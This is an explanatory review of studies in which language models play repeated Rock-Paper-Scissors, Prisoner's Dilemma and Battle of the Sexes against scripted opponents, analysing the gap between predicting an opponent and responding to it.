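Mistral Large probably did not work out the cycle. Its five match totals averaged 20.8, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Because 24 is the maximum, it must have scored 24 in four matches and 8 in the other. A player can score 24 only by winning every round, including the first few, before the script has shown its sequence. The chance of guessing three rounds correctly is one in 27, so something other than lucky guessing probably explains four perfect scores in five matches.

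Mistral Large probably follows each of its own moves with the move that beats it, going from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. A player with this habit chooses its moves without regard to the script's. If the script cycles in the same order and opens with Rock, the player wins every round by opening with Paper, ties every round by opening with Rock, and loses every round by opening with Scissors.

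Mistral Large's other results fit this habit. If a player with this habit plays Rock, both it and the last-move player choose Paper in the next round, so every round after the first is a tie. Mistral Large averaged 0.8 against the last-move player with a standard deviation of 0.8, whereas random play would give a standard deviation of about 4. Its matches against copies of itself were almost as even, with an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

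Llama 3.3 shows the same signs. It also scored close to zero in every match against the last-move player. Against the cycle player, its average and standard deviation are exactly what three perfect matches and two totals of 1 would give. This is an inference from the totals, and the move-by-move records could confirm or refute it.

A direct test of prediction also suggests that Llama 3.3 did not recognize the cycle. In *PyGAAMAS*, a set of experiments on models as social agents, Maxime Morge asked models to predict the next move of an opponent that repeated one move, alternated between two or cycled through all three. A correct prediction earned 1 point, so random guessing would average a third of a point per round. Llama 3.3, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small and Qwen3 did clearly better than guessing against the opponent that repeated one move. All other results, including GPT-4.5's against that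 opponent and every model's against the longer patterns, were barely better than guessing.

Morge then had the models choose a move against the constant opponent. Only Llama 3.3 reliably chose the winning move, even though Mixtral, Mistral Small and Qwen3 had predicted the opponent correctly.

### A habit that beats one script and loses to another

A habit can also lose a match. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 against two scripts that react to the last result:

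- The win-stay script repeats its move after a win. After a loss, it switches to the move that beats its last one.
- The win-switch script switches after a win to the move that loses to its last one. After a loss, it repeats its move.

Both scripts follow their rule 80% of the time and choose at random after a tie. Each model played three 50-round matches against each script. Rock beat Scissors by 4 points to 0, the other wins were 3 to 1, and a tie gave both players 2. In equilibrium, a player chooses Paper half the time and Rock and Scissors a quarter of the time each.

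The next table shows how many more rounds each player won than the script did. The last row is a calculation.

| Player | Win-stay script | Win-switch script |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Six models, on average | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | +6.0 | +0.7 |
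| Player who knows the rule | about +30 | about +30 |

Zheng and colleagues found that after a loss, many of the models switched to the move that loses to the one they had just played. GPT-4o and o1 did this more than 70% of the time in matches between models. For example, if the script's Paper beats the model's Rock, a model following this pattern plays Scissors next. The win-stay script repeats Paper, so the model wins. The win-switch script plays Rock, so the model loses again, and it can keep losing for many rounds if it continues the pattern. The same pattern can therefore produce both the wins against one script and the losses to the other, without the model having worked out either rule.

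People adapted more, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the win-switch script than against the win-stay script. Repeating is the right reply to the win-switch script because that script usually repeats its move after a loss. But people got only about a fifth of the wins available to someone who knew the rule.

The average makes the evidence that models in general lose to the win-switch script look stronger than it is. With three matches per pairing, random play would typically give an average about 3 wins above or below zero. DeepSeek R1's result is far outside that range and accounts for more than half of the models' combined deficit. The other five models' results are not clearly different from zero.

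Habit may also have helped Claude in the 24-round matches. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking often followed a move with the one it beats, even after winning. A player who always does this cycles through Rock, Scissors and Paper and beats the last-move player in every round after the first. These two models have the highest averages against that script, 16.6 and 17.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 19.6 against the cycle player is better evidence of inference. That script repeats Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order, and the habit would score about zero against it.

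A fixed habit can also earn points against the frequency player. If the frequency player breaks ties at random, a player who cycles through Rock, Scissors and Paper averages 12 points against it, and one who cycles in the opposite order averages 4. All eight models average between 5.4 and 11.8, so a total in this range is weak evidence that a model has understood the script. This does not prove that habit produced the scores, because the same habits could earn almost nothing if the frequency player broke ties another way.

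### When poor randomizing costs points

Language models are often bad at choosing moves at random. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o mini play single rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 100 games for each of seven prompts. On average, the model chose Rock 77% of the time, Paper 12% and Scissors 11%. Asking it to choose randomly did not help, as it then chose Rock 90% of the time. It chose Rock 87% of the time when the prompt added that randomizing was the best strategy.

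This bias does not lower a player's expected score against a fixed cycle, because the cycle player ignores its opponent's moves. If the cycle uses each move equally often, a player who picks Rock 77% of the time regardless of the cycle expects zero points, the same as a perfectly random player. To do better, a player has to stop randomizing and play the move that beats the next one in the cycle.

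The same bias loses points against a script that reacts. Suppose a player draws each move independently with GPT-4o mini's frequencies. It repeats its last move in about 62% of rounds, and loses to the last-move player each time it does. It wins only about 19% of rounds, so it loses about 10 points over 24 rounds. The frequency player does even better against this opponent, gaining about 15 points, because it plays Paper every time once Rock is the opponent's most common move.

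None of the eight models in the 24-round matches lost points on average to either of these scripts. The models could see the history, and many seem to have switched moves between rounds instead of repeating a favorite. A model's choices in single rounds therefore poorly predict how it plays a match. When Vidler and Walsh had GPT-4o mini play repeated games against a copy of itself, with the history in the prompt, play settled into a stalemate. Vidler and Walsh see this as a sign of loss aversion, but two copies with the same habit would also tie.

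Some of Brockbank and Vul's other scripts are harder to beat because they learn the player's habits. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes one that counts how often the player repeats its last move, switches to the move that would beat it, or switches to the move it would beat. The script uses these counts to predict the player's next move and plays the move that beats it. Each time the player uses one of the three patterns, that pattern's count rises and its chance of winning the next round stays the same or falls, so even a pattern that wins at first stops working if the player relies on it.

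A player can still beat this script by tracking the same counts the script does. If the player has mostly repeated its moves and last played Rock, the script predicts Rock and plays Paper, so Scissors wins. But playing Scissors changes the counts, so the player has to update them before every move.

Wang and colleagues found that both people and models generally won less often against scripts of this kind than against those with fixed rules. One possible reason is that both played like the programs that best predicted their moves. Those programs all forecast the opponent's next move from its past moves, and none accounts for an opponent that is also forecasting.

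## Tests that separate predicting the opponent from answering it

A model that loses to a predictable script may have failed to predict its moves, or it may have predicted them and failed to play the winning reply. Total points don't distinguish these cases, so some researchers also ask the model to predict the opponent's next move. Akata and colleagues ran an early version of this test with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated between the options, but it did not alternate to match them. It coordinated better when the prompt had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

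Riemer and colleagues built their study around the difference between predicting an opponent's move and answering it. In 100-round matches against an opponent that always repeated one move, they used one prompt to ask the model for its own move and a separate prompt to ask what the opponent would play. Each model played between 30 and 100 matches, compared with five per pairing in Georgousis and colleagues' study.

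### Two measures and a link between them

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others think or will do. Riemer and colleagues call predicting another player *literal* theory of mind and adapting one's own play to that player *functional* theory of mind. They define the literal loss over T rounds as

D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T)),

where a₁ to a_T are the opponent's actual moves, â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones and D is a measure of distance. The function φ lets a tester compare something more abstract than moves, such as intentions. In these matches φ leaves the moves as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. The functional measure is regret, the model's shortfall from the best strategy.

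A third figure connects the two: the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best response to the model's predictions. Suppose the opponent plays Rock. A player who wrongly expects Paper chooses Scissors and loses, for a regret of 2, while one who wrongly expects Scissors chooses Rock and ties, for a regret of 1. If both errors are equally common, each wrong prediction adds 1.5 points of regret on average. A model that predicts 96.8% of moves correctly would have a regret of only 1.5 × 0.032 = 0.048 points a round if it acted on its predictions.

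### Accurate predictions and random play

The table shows results for Rock-Paper-Scissors. The first row gives results for the simple learning program that kept a table of past results, and the last row is calculated.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had answered its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
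| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Random play | 33.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost as well as the learner but lost about twelve times as many points. Its 95% confidence interval for regret runs from 0.90 to 1.04, so its play was no better than random. In all three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version predicted slightly worse and played slightly better than the base version, though the differences in play are within the error margins.

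High accuracy in this test may require little more than copying. The history describes every round with the same sentence pattern, and the prediction prompt starts another such sentence but stops just before the opponent's move. After twenty lines that end in the same move, a model trained to continue text will write that move again. When Riemer and colleagues instead asked Mixtral directly about the opponent's move, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, although both prompts included the history. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model has a belief about its opponent that it could use elsewhere.

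*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) points out another weakness of asking for the belief and the move in separate calls. A mismatch may mean that the model did not use the belief it stated, or that its move followed a different, unstated belief. The paper reports such mismatches for three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games with hidden information, such as simplified poker and Liar's Dice. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on a best response to their stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% by chance.

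### Putting the answer in the prompt

Riemer and colleagues' strongest test avoids both problems by including the model's prediction in the prompt that asks for its move. They call this method social prompting and took it from Akata and colleagues. Mixtral received its own predictions, 92.0% of which were correct. It would have lost 0.119 points a round if it had answered them, but it lost 0.643.

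Llama 3 70B Instruct also played with other prompts, some of which included the opponent's actual next move. The moves had neutral names (J, F and B), and the opponent played the same one every round. The question-answer prompt is a zero-shot prompt that asks for a move in a fixed format. With the "summary" prompts, the model summarizes the rules and history, then chooses a move based on that summary. With "plans and insights", it writes down plans and conclusions that it sees again in the next round, and with Reflexion, it keeps notes on what it should have done differently.

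| Prompt for Llama 3 70B | Predictions correct, Rock-Paper-Scissors | Regret, Rock-Paper-Scissors | Regret, Battle of the Sexes | Regret, Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer | 72.4% | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Chain-of-thought | 39.3% | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Chain-of-thought, three examples | 50.2% | 0.121 | 0.526 | 2.773 |
| Summary | 86.1% | 0.224 | 1.855 | 0.808 |
| Summary, then chain-of-thought | 81.4% | 0.234 | 2.030 | 0.679 |
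| Plans and insights | 88.2% | 0.173 | 2.405 | 0.711 |
| Reflexion | 81.8% | 0.465 | 3.348 | 1.076 |
| Own prediction, from a direct question | 63.5% | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Own prediction, from text completion | 93.1% | 0.378 | 3.437 | 0.803 |
| Opponent's actual move | – | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Actual move, told to maximize points | – | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Actual move, no history | – | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
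| Actual move, told to maximize, no payoffs | – | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| Random play | 33.3% | 1.0 | 4.25 | 1.75 |

A player who knows the opponent's next move can win every round of Rock-Paper-Scissors, so its regret should be zero. Llama 3 had this knowledge but still averaged 0.238 points of regret a round, nearly three times as much as the learner, which began without knowing the opponent or the payoffs. Better predictions did not reliably help. The model's regret was higher with predictions that were 93.1% correct than with ones that were 63.5% correct.

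With the history removed, Llama 3 still had the opponent's move and the payoffs, but it played worse than random in Rock-Paper-Scissors. (The published table labels this version as having the history added, but Riemer and colleagues' discussion only makes sense if the history was missing.) With the payoffs removed and the history kept, it lost only 0.103. These results suggest that Llama 3 found its replies by looking up which of its moves had won before, and that it had trouble working out a winning move from the rules.

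A model can also predict worse than it plays. With a chain-of-thought prompt, Llama 3 predicted only 39.3% of moves correctly, close to chance, but its regret was 0.213. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.911. The wording of the prediction prompt may partly explain the poor predictions. The question about which option the other player chose is followed by the instruction to "choose the best action by thinking step by step", so the model may sometimes have answered with its own best move.

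For Mistral Large 2, the strongest open model in the study, the gap was already small in Rock-Paper-Scissors. With the question-answer prompt, it predicted 91.1% of moves correctly and lost 0.181 a round, compared with 0.133 if it had followed its predictions. The gap was much larger in the Battle of the Sexes, where it lost 1.955 a round but would have lost 0.575 by following its predictions.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a "knowing-doing gap", which also occurs outside games with an opponent. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model's written reasoning identified the best option 89% of the time in a task like choosing among slot machines, but the model did not reliably choose that option. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes three example failures in which a model moving through a grid reported that a direction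 was blocked and then chose it.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma results differ

The three worked examples that gave Llama 3 its best chain-of-thought score in Rock-Paper-Scissors gave it by far its worst score in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, two cooperators get 8 points each, two defectors get 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting is the best response to both constant opponents. Compared with always defecting, random play loses 1 point a round against the opponent that cooperates and 2.5 against the one that defects, an average of 1.75. With the examples, Llama 3 lost 2.773 ± 0.730, so it did worse than random.

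In this game, a player who cooperates with the cooperator and defects against the defector gives up 2 points a round against the first and almost nothing against the second, for an average regret of about 1.0. Llama 3's regret of 0.996 with the question-answer prompt fits this well, and Fontana and colleagues had found the same behavior in Llama 3. Most of these prompts do not tell the model to maximize its points, so a regret near 1.0 may reflect unwillingness to exploit a cooperator rather than failure to work out the best response.

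Reciprocity can explain at most 1.0 of the 2.773, the amount that comes from cooperating with the cooperator in every round, so Llama 3 must also have cooperated with the constant defector in about 70% of rounds or more. Its predictions were better with the examples (83.8%) than without them (72.7%). Riemer and colleagues adapted the examples to each game but print only those for the Battle of the Sexes, where the best response is always to match the partner. If the Prisoner's Dilemma examples also showed the model matching a cooperative partner, Llama 3 may have copied that move, but this is a guess.

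(Their third figure is unreliable in this game. Since defection is the best response to either prediction, a player who answers the predictions should have zero regret against a constant opponent, however bad the predictions are. The published values run from 0.07 to 1.67.)

### A model trained to reason

Riemer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its R1 model. In this test the moves had their usual names. The model played the constant opponents and a set of reactive ones that they call "tit-for-tat style". In Rock-Paper-Scissors the reactive opponent is the last-move player. In the other two games it copies the model's previous move, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is classical tit-for-tat.

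| Game and opponent | Learner's regret | R1 distillation's regret | Moves the distillation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, constant | 0.083 | 0.074 | 63.7% |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, last-move player | 0.224 | 0.906 | 38.6% |
| Battle of the Sexes, constant | 0.211 | 0.126 | 97.2% |
| Battle of the Sexes, copies last move | 0.468 | 0.045 | 94.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, constant | 0.086 | 0.121 | 83.1% |
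| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | 0.248 | 4.789 | 88.9% |

Against constant opponents, this model matched or nearly matched the learner in every game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors it did so even though it correctly predicted barely two thirds of the opponent's moves, which never changed. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling. To win that often, the model must have worked out the pattern in some form when choosing its own moves.

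The last-move player was a much harder opponent, and the reasoning model did barely better than random play against it. Mixtral, Llama 3 and Mistral Large 2 lost between 0.90 and 1.54 points a round to the same script with every prompt. Similarly, in Georgousis and colleagues' shorter matches, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 scored about one point in 24 rounds against it.

The reported regret of 4.789 against tit-for-tat is impossible under the published payoffs. The best possible total over 100 rounds is 99 × 8 + 10 = 802, from cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The worst is 500, which a player can get by defecting 99 times and then cooperating once, so average regret cannot exceed 3.02 points a round. Riemer and colleagues may have compared this row with 10 points a round, the highest payoff in a single round. If so, the model averaged 5.2 points and its true regret was about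 2.8, similar to Llama 3's with most prompts. Defecting in every round averages 5.05 points, so the model probably defected most of the time.

Its prediction accuracy of 88.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a player who always defects sees tit-for-tat defect in every round after the first and can predict this almost perfectly while losing nearly 3 points a round. To do better, the player has to know how the opponent would respond to cooperation, which it can't learn just by predicting the next move correctly. The worked examples did help one model, Mistral Large 2, which lost 2.657 points a round against tit-for-tat with a plain chain-of-thought prompt and 0.417 with three examples.

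### Is equilibrium play the right standard?

Some game theorists would object that a player who mixes Rock, Paper and Scissors evenly is doing nothing wrong, since no opponent can exploit that strategy. Riemer and colleagues agree for closed systems in which every player is an AI. But they argue that language models mostly deal with people and other imperfect agents, and that preparing for the worst possible opponent gives up points a player could earn from the actual one. They also grant that people may not want an AI to exploit them when interests conflict, which they see as a reason to measure the ability and add safeguards.

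Their other two games provide stronger evidence, because the models lost points in both and equilibrium play cannot explain those losses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium player always defects and so would have no regret against either constant opponent. In the Battle of the Sexes, matching a partner who never changes is also an equilibrium. An even mix in Rock-Paper-Scissors also doesn't show that a model computed the equilibrium, since a player with no idea what to do would look the same.

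These results show that a model can predict an opponent well and still respond to it badly. They give little evidence of how common this is now, because the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025 and all have openly available weights.

### How much of the gap remains in newer models

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, repeated the comparison with randomly drawn payoffs. The opponent chose between two moves with fixed probabilities that the model did not know. The researchers asked three open-weight models for their beliefs and also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the opponent's probabilities from a language model's internal activity just before it answers. They then calculated what a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned.

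The best response would have raised expected payoffs in about 95% of games. This figure overstates the problem, because a model that chose the better move with 99% probability would still gain a little by always choosing it. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, and a best response to the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The estimate may not reflect much insight, since a linear model given only the payoffs and past moves predicted this quantity almost as accurately as the probe.

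Part of the loss came from the move labels. Llama 3.1 often put more than 90% of its probability on move A when A was the best response, but much less on B when B was best. It still favored A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. They also altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent. This shifted play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the information about the opponent influenced the choice only weakly.

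The gap is smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model that answered without written reasoning. A best response to its stated belief would have raised payoffs in only 8.5% of trials when the game had two moves to choose from, but in 28.1% when it had three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for a particular letter. Sobotka and colleagues do not report the same payoff comparison for these two models.

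### From evidence to move inside a reasoning trace

The studies above compare a model's belief with its move but do not trace how the belief leads to the move. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) traced this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller relative of the model that Riemer and colleagues tested. The model played 250 Prisoner's Dilemma matches of 30 rounds with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It played 50 matches against each of five scripts: an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round.

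They split the model's written reasoning into sentences and interrupted it after each one with two multiple-choice questions, asking which kind of opponent it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. The probabilities of the possible answers let them plot how the model's belief and intended move changed during the reasoning. They also deleted single sentences to see which ones affected the text that followed.

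For all five opponents, the model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its intended move did. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against the constant defector, 40% against the unconditional cooperator, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice of move settled at 98%. In one round against the unconditional cooperator, the model switched to defection within about five sentences of becoming sure who it was facing. This order is consistent with beliefs driving moves, but it could also arise because the model usually writes about the opponent first and the decision last. No experiment tested whether changing the belief alone would change the move.

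The next table shows how reasoning changed the model's answers, averaged over all rounds.

| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after | Probability of best move before | Probability of best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.7% | 87.8% | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| Constant defector | 90.6% | 96.0% | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Random player | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.320 | 0.868 |
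| Grim trigger | 9.7% | 20.7% | 0.407 | 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Much of the improvement from reasoning is a general shift toward defecting. Reasoning seems to help against the first three opponents and grim trigger, and to hurt against tit-for-tat. Defection is the best move against the first three, and also against grim trigger once the model has defected. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of about 0.3 against both the first three opponents and tit-for-tat. Afterward the probability was between 0.65 and 0.94. This shift also explains how the model could play well against a random opponent that it rarely identified. The high figure for grim trigger is also misleading because it includes rounds where defection is correct only because the model's own earlier defection ended cooperation.

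Against tit-for-tat, the shift loses points. With a 70% chance that the game continues after each round, cooperating throughout earns 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average, while constant defection earns 5 + 0.7 × 1 / 0.3, or about 7.3. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final answer was the wrong opponent, tit-for-tat had been the leading answer earlier in the same reasoning. In one example, the reasoning treated tit-for-tat as certain for about 17 sentences, then returned to an old defection in the record and rejected tit-for-tat within eight more sentences.

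Identification also got worse as these matches went on. The average probability that the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Each time the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible record is identical to a constant defector's. By then the model's own play has removed the evidence that would distinguish the two opponents, so the model isn't misreading what it sees. It could recover that evidence by cooperating once, giving up 1 point in that round, and seeing whether the opponent cooperates in the next.

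The model also seems to have represented risks that it did not write down. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model is inclined to produce from its activity at intermediate layers. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words such as "sucker" and "vulnerable" often appeared too, but in 96.9% of the rounds where they appeared, the model never wrote them. The method collects the top 20 candidates at every position in a long text, so some of these words may have had no effect on the move.

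These matches, played by a 14-billion-parameter model, suggest a possible reason why its 32-billion-parameter relative lost so heavily to tit-for-tat in Riemer and colleagues' study while predicting most of tit-for-tat's moves. If the larger model also defected early, it would have faced a long run of defections that was easy to predict and made further defection look right. However, results from one 14-billion-parameter model cannot show how larger ones reason.

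## Chain-of-thought, persona prompts and trained reasoning

Telling a model to reason before it moves helps mainly if it would otherwise answer immediately. Georgousis and colleagues ran the same matches with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and persona prompts, and with each prompt the model gave one answer per round. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the chain-of-thought prompt raised the scores of Claude models with thinking switched off, but had no average effect on those with it switched on.

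### Averages that hide opposite effects

The next table gives average totals over all eight model variants under the normal rules. Each average is calculated from the published tables and covers 40 matches.

| Game and opponent | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Persona | Realistic best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, cycle player | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.4 | about 21 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, last-move player | 10.0 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 22 to 24 |
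| Rock-Paper-Scissors, frequency player | 8.6 | 8.2 | 9.1 | up to 24 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, equilibrium player | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cycle player | 56.2 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 64 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defector | 29.8 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 32 |

The average score against the equilibrium player changed by 1.2 points, even though no prompt can change the expected score against it, so differences of about a point in Rock-Paper-Scissors are just luck. The chain-of-thought prompt's gain of 5 points against the last-move player is much larger. Results for individual models show that the prompt's apparent lack of effect against the cycle player is misleading.

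| Model | Cycle player: zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Persona | Last-move player: zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
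| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 17.8 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | 19.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −1.0 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 12.6 |

With the chain-of-thought prompt, Mistral Large falls from the highest score against the cycle player to the lowest, −1.0, while the average of the other seven models rises from 13.9 to 16.5. The prompt apparently broke Mistral Large's habit of going from Rock to Paper to Scissors, so it lost its lucky wins against the cycle player and began to beat the last-move player instead of tying with it. Its lower score is therefore probably not a loss of skill, but written reasoning also did not help it find the cycle player's repeating sequence within 24 rounds.

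Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose instead, from 13.6 to 19.6 points. With five matches per prompt, that difference could be luck. Its scores also became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 12.5 to 1.3, which is harder to attribute to luck. Against the last-move player, the model gained 15.4 points, well outside the range that luck would explain.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 account for almost all of the rise in scores against the last-move player. All three scored below 5 with the zero-shot prompt. The changes in the other five models add up to 0.2 points. Against the frequency player, the chain-of-thought prompt made no clear difference to any model.

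### The Prisoner's Dilemma and invalid answers

With the chain-of-thought prompt, seven of the eight variants scored higher against the Prisoner's Dilemma cycle player, but only because they cooperated less. This fits the general shift toward defection that Das and Dube found in a small reasoning model.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result looks more like adaptation. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it cooperated with the cycle player in about 10% of rounds, down from about 40%, but still cooperated with copies of itself in every round. However, a grim-trigger player would behave in much the same way. If the cycle opens with a defection, grim trigger scores 63, close to Claude's average of 61.2.

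Some low scores in this game have little to do with strategy. With the chain-of-thought prompt, DeepSeek R1 averaged only 23.6 against the last-move player, although it almost never cooperated and constant defection earns at least 32. With the persona prompt, Mistral Large averaged 18.6 against the constant defector, with a standard deviation of 10.6. A match with only valid moves earns at least 16, and five such totals averaging 18.6 can have a standard deviation of at most 5.8, so at least one match must have ended below 16.

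The likely cause is invalid answers. Georgousis and colleagues report that only these two models gave any in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly through formatting errors, and consider them too rare to matter. They are too rare to matter in the study as a whole, but they do affect these two results. Without Mistral Large, the average against the constant defector is 30.6 with the zero-shot prompt and 30.7 with the persona prompt, so the small drop in the first table disappears.

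### What the persona prompt adds

The persona prompt is worded much like the chain-of-thought prompt. It asks the model to consider several perspectives and then "reflect briefly on the opponent's behavior", while the chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to analyze that behavior step by step. The two prompts had nearly the same effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but Llama 3.3 averaged 19.0 against the cycle player with chain-of-thought and 6.2 with the persona prompt. Llama's scores varied a lot between matches under both prompts, so the gap is suggestive at best.

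Six of the eight variants scored lower with the persona prompt than with chain-of-thought against the last-move player, though mostly by a small margin. The persona prompt also used more tokens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where total scores differ little between prompts, every variant earned the fewest points per thousand tokens with the persona prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 18.4 with the zero-shot prompt, 9.0 with chain-of-thought and 7.5 with the persona prompt. Mistral Large earned 27.0, 6.1 and 4.5, respectively.

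These results give little reason to prefer the persona prompt, but they provide little evidence about persona prompts that name characters and have them discuss the problem.

### Built-in thinking compared with none

Two of the Claude models played both with and without thinking. The next table shows how many points thinking added to each model's score in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

| Opponent | Claude 3.7, zero-shot | Claude 3.7, chain-of-thought | Claude Sonnet 4, zero-shot | Claude Sonnet 4, chain-of-thought |
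|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle player | +6.0 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Last-move player | +12.8 | −4.6 | +5.8 | +2.4 |
| Frequency player | −1.2 | +1.6 | +1.2 | −2.4 |

Built-in thinking added an average of 4.3 points with the zero-shot prompt but subtracted 0.2 with the chain-of-thought prompt. Similarly, the chain-of-thought prompt added an average of 4.5 points for the versions without thinking and 0.0 for those with it. Each of these averages has a margin of error of about 3 points, so combining the two may have a small extra benefit. Still, the prompt and the built-in mode seem to be substitutes, since either one gets the model to reason and adding the other does little.

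The reported limit of 50 output tokens probably did not cover the thinking, because a gain of 12.8 points against the last-move player would be hard to explain if it had.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, thinking made less difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 54.8 without it and 52.8 with it against the cycle player. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 55.8 to 63.4 with thinking because it almost stopped cooperating. Georgousis and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning may hinder cooperation between models, since Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often defected against their own copies. Thinking alone cannot be the cause, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with its copies in every round with or without it.

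Their points-per-token figures don't establish whether thinking is worth the extra tokens. They write that thinking often lowers the points earned per token, but in their Prisoner's Dilemma table the thinking versions earned more points per token than the ordinary ones with all three prompts. With the zero-shot prompt, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 earned 11.6 points per thousand tokens with thinking and 7.5 without. This is most likely because the token count left out the thinking text.

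### Predicting the other player before choosing

A chain-of-thought prompt leaves the model to decide what to reason about. Akata and colleagues designed a narrower method, *social chain-of-thought*, which asks for one particular step. In each round it works like this:

1. The prompt gives the rules and the history, and asks which option the other player will choose.
2. The model answers with a prediction.
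3. A second question asks the model for its own choice, with that prediction in view.

The method was tested on GPT-4 in ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes against a script that alternated between Football and Ballet, starting with Football. If both players chose Football, GPT-4 got 10 points and the script got 7. If both chose Ballet, GPT-4 got 7 and the script got 10. A player who matches the script in every round earns 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points.

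Without social chain-of-thought, GPT-4 chose Football in all ten rounds, which matched the script in five of them and earned 50 points. It could predict the script's alternating choices from round 5 onward when it was playing, and from round 3 when the prompt described a match between two other players. With social chain-of-thought, it matched the script in eight rounds. The published percentages imply that it missed two of the five Ballet rounds and earned 71 points.

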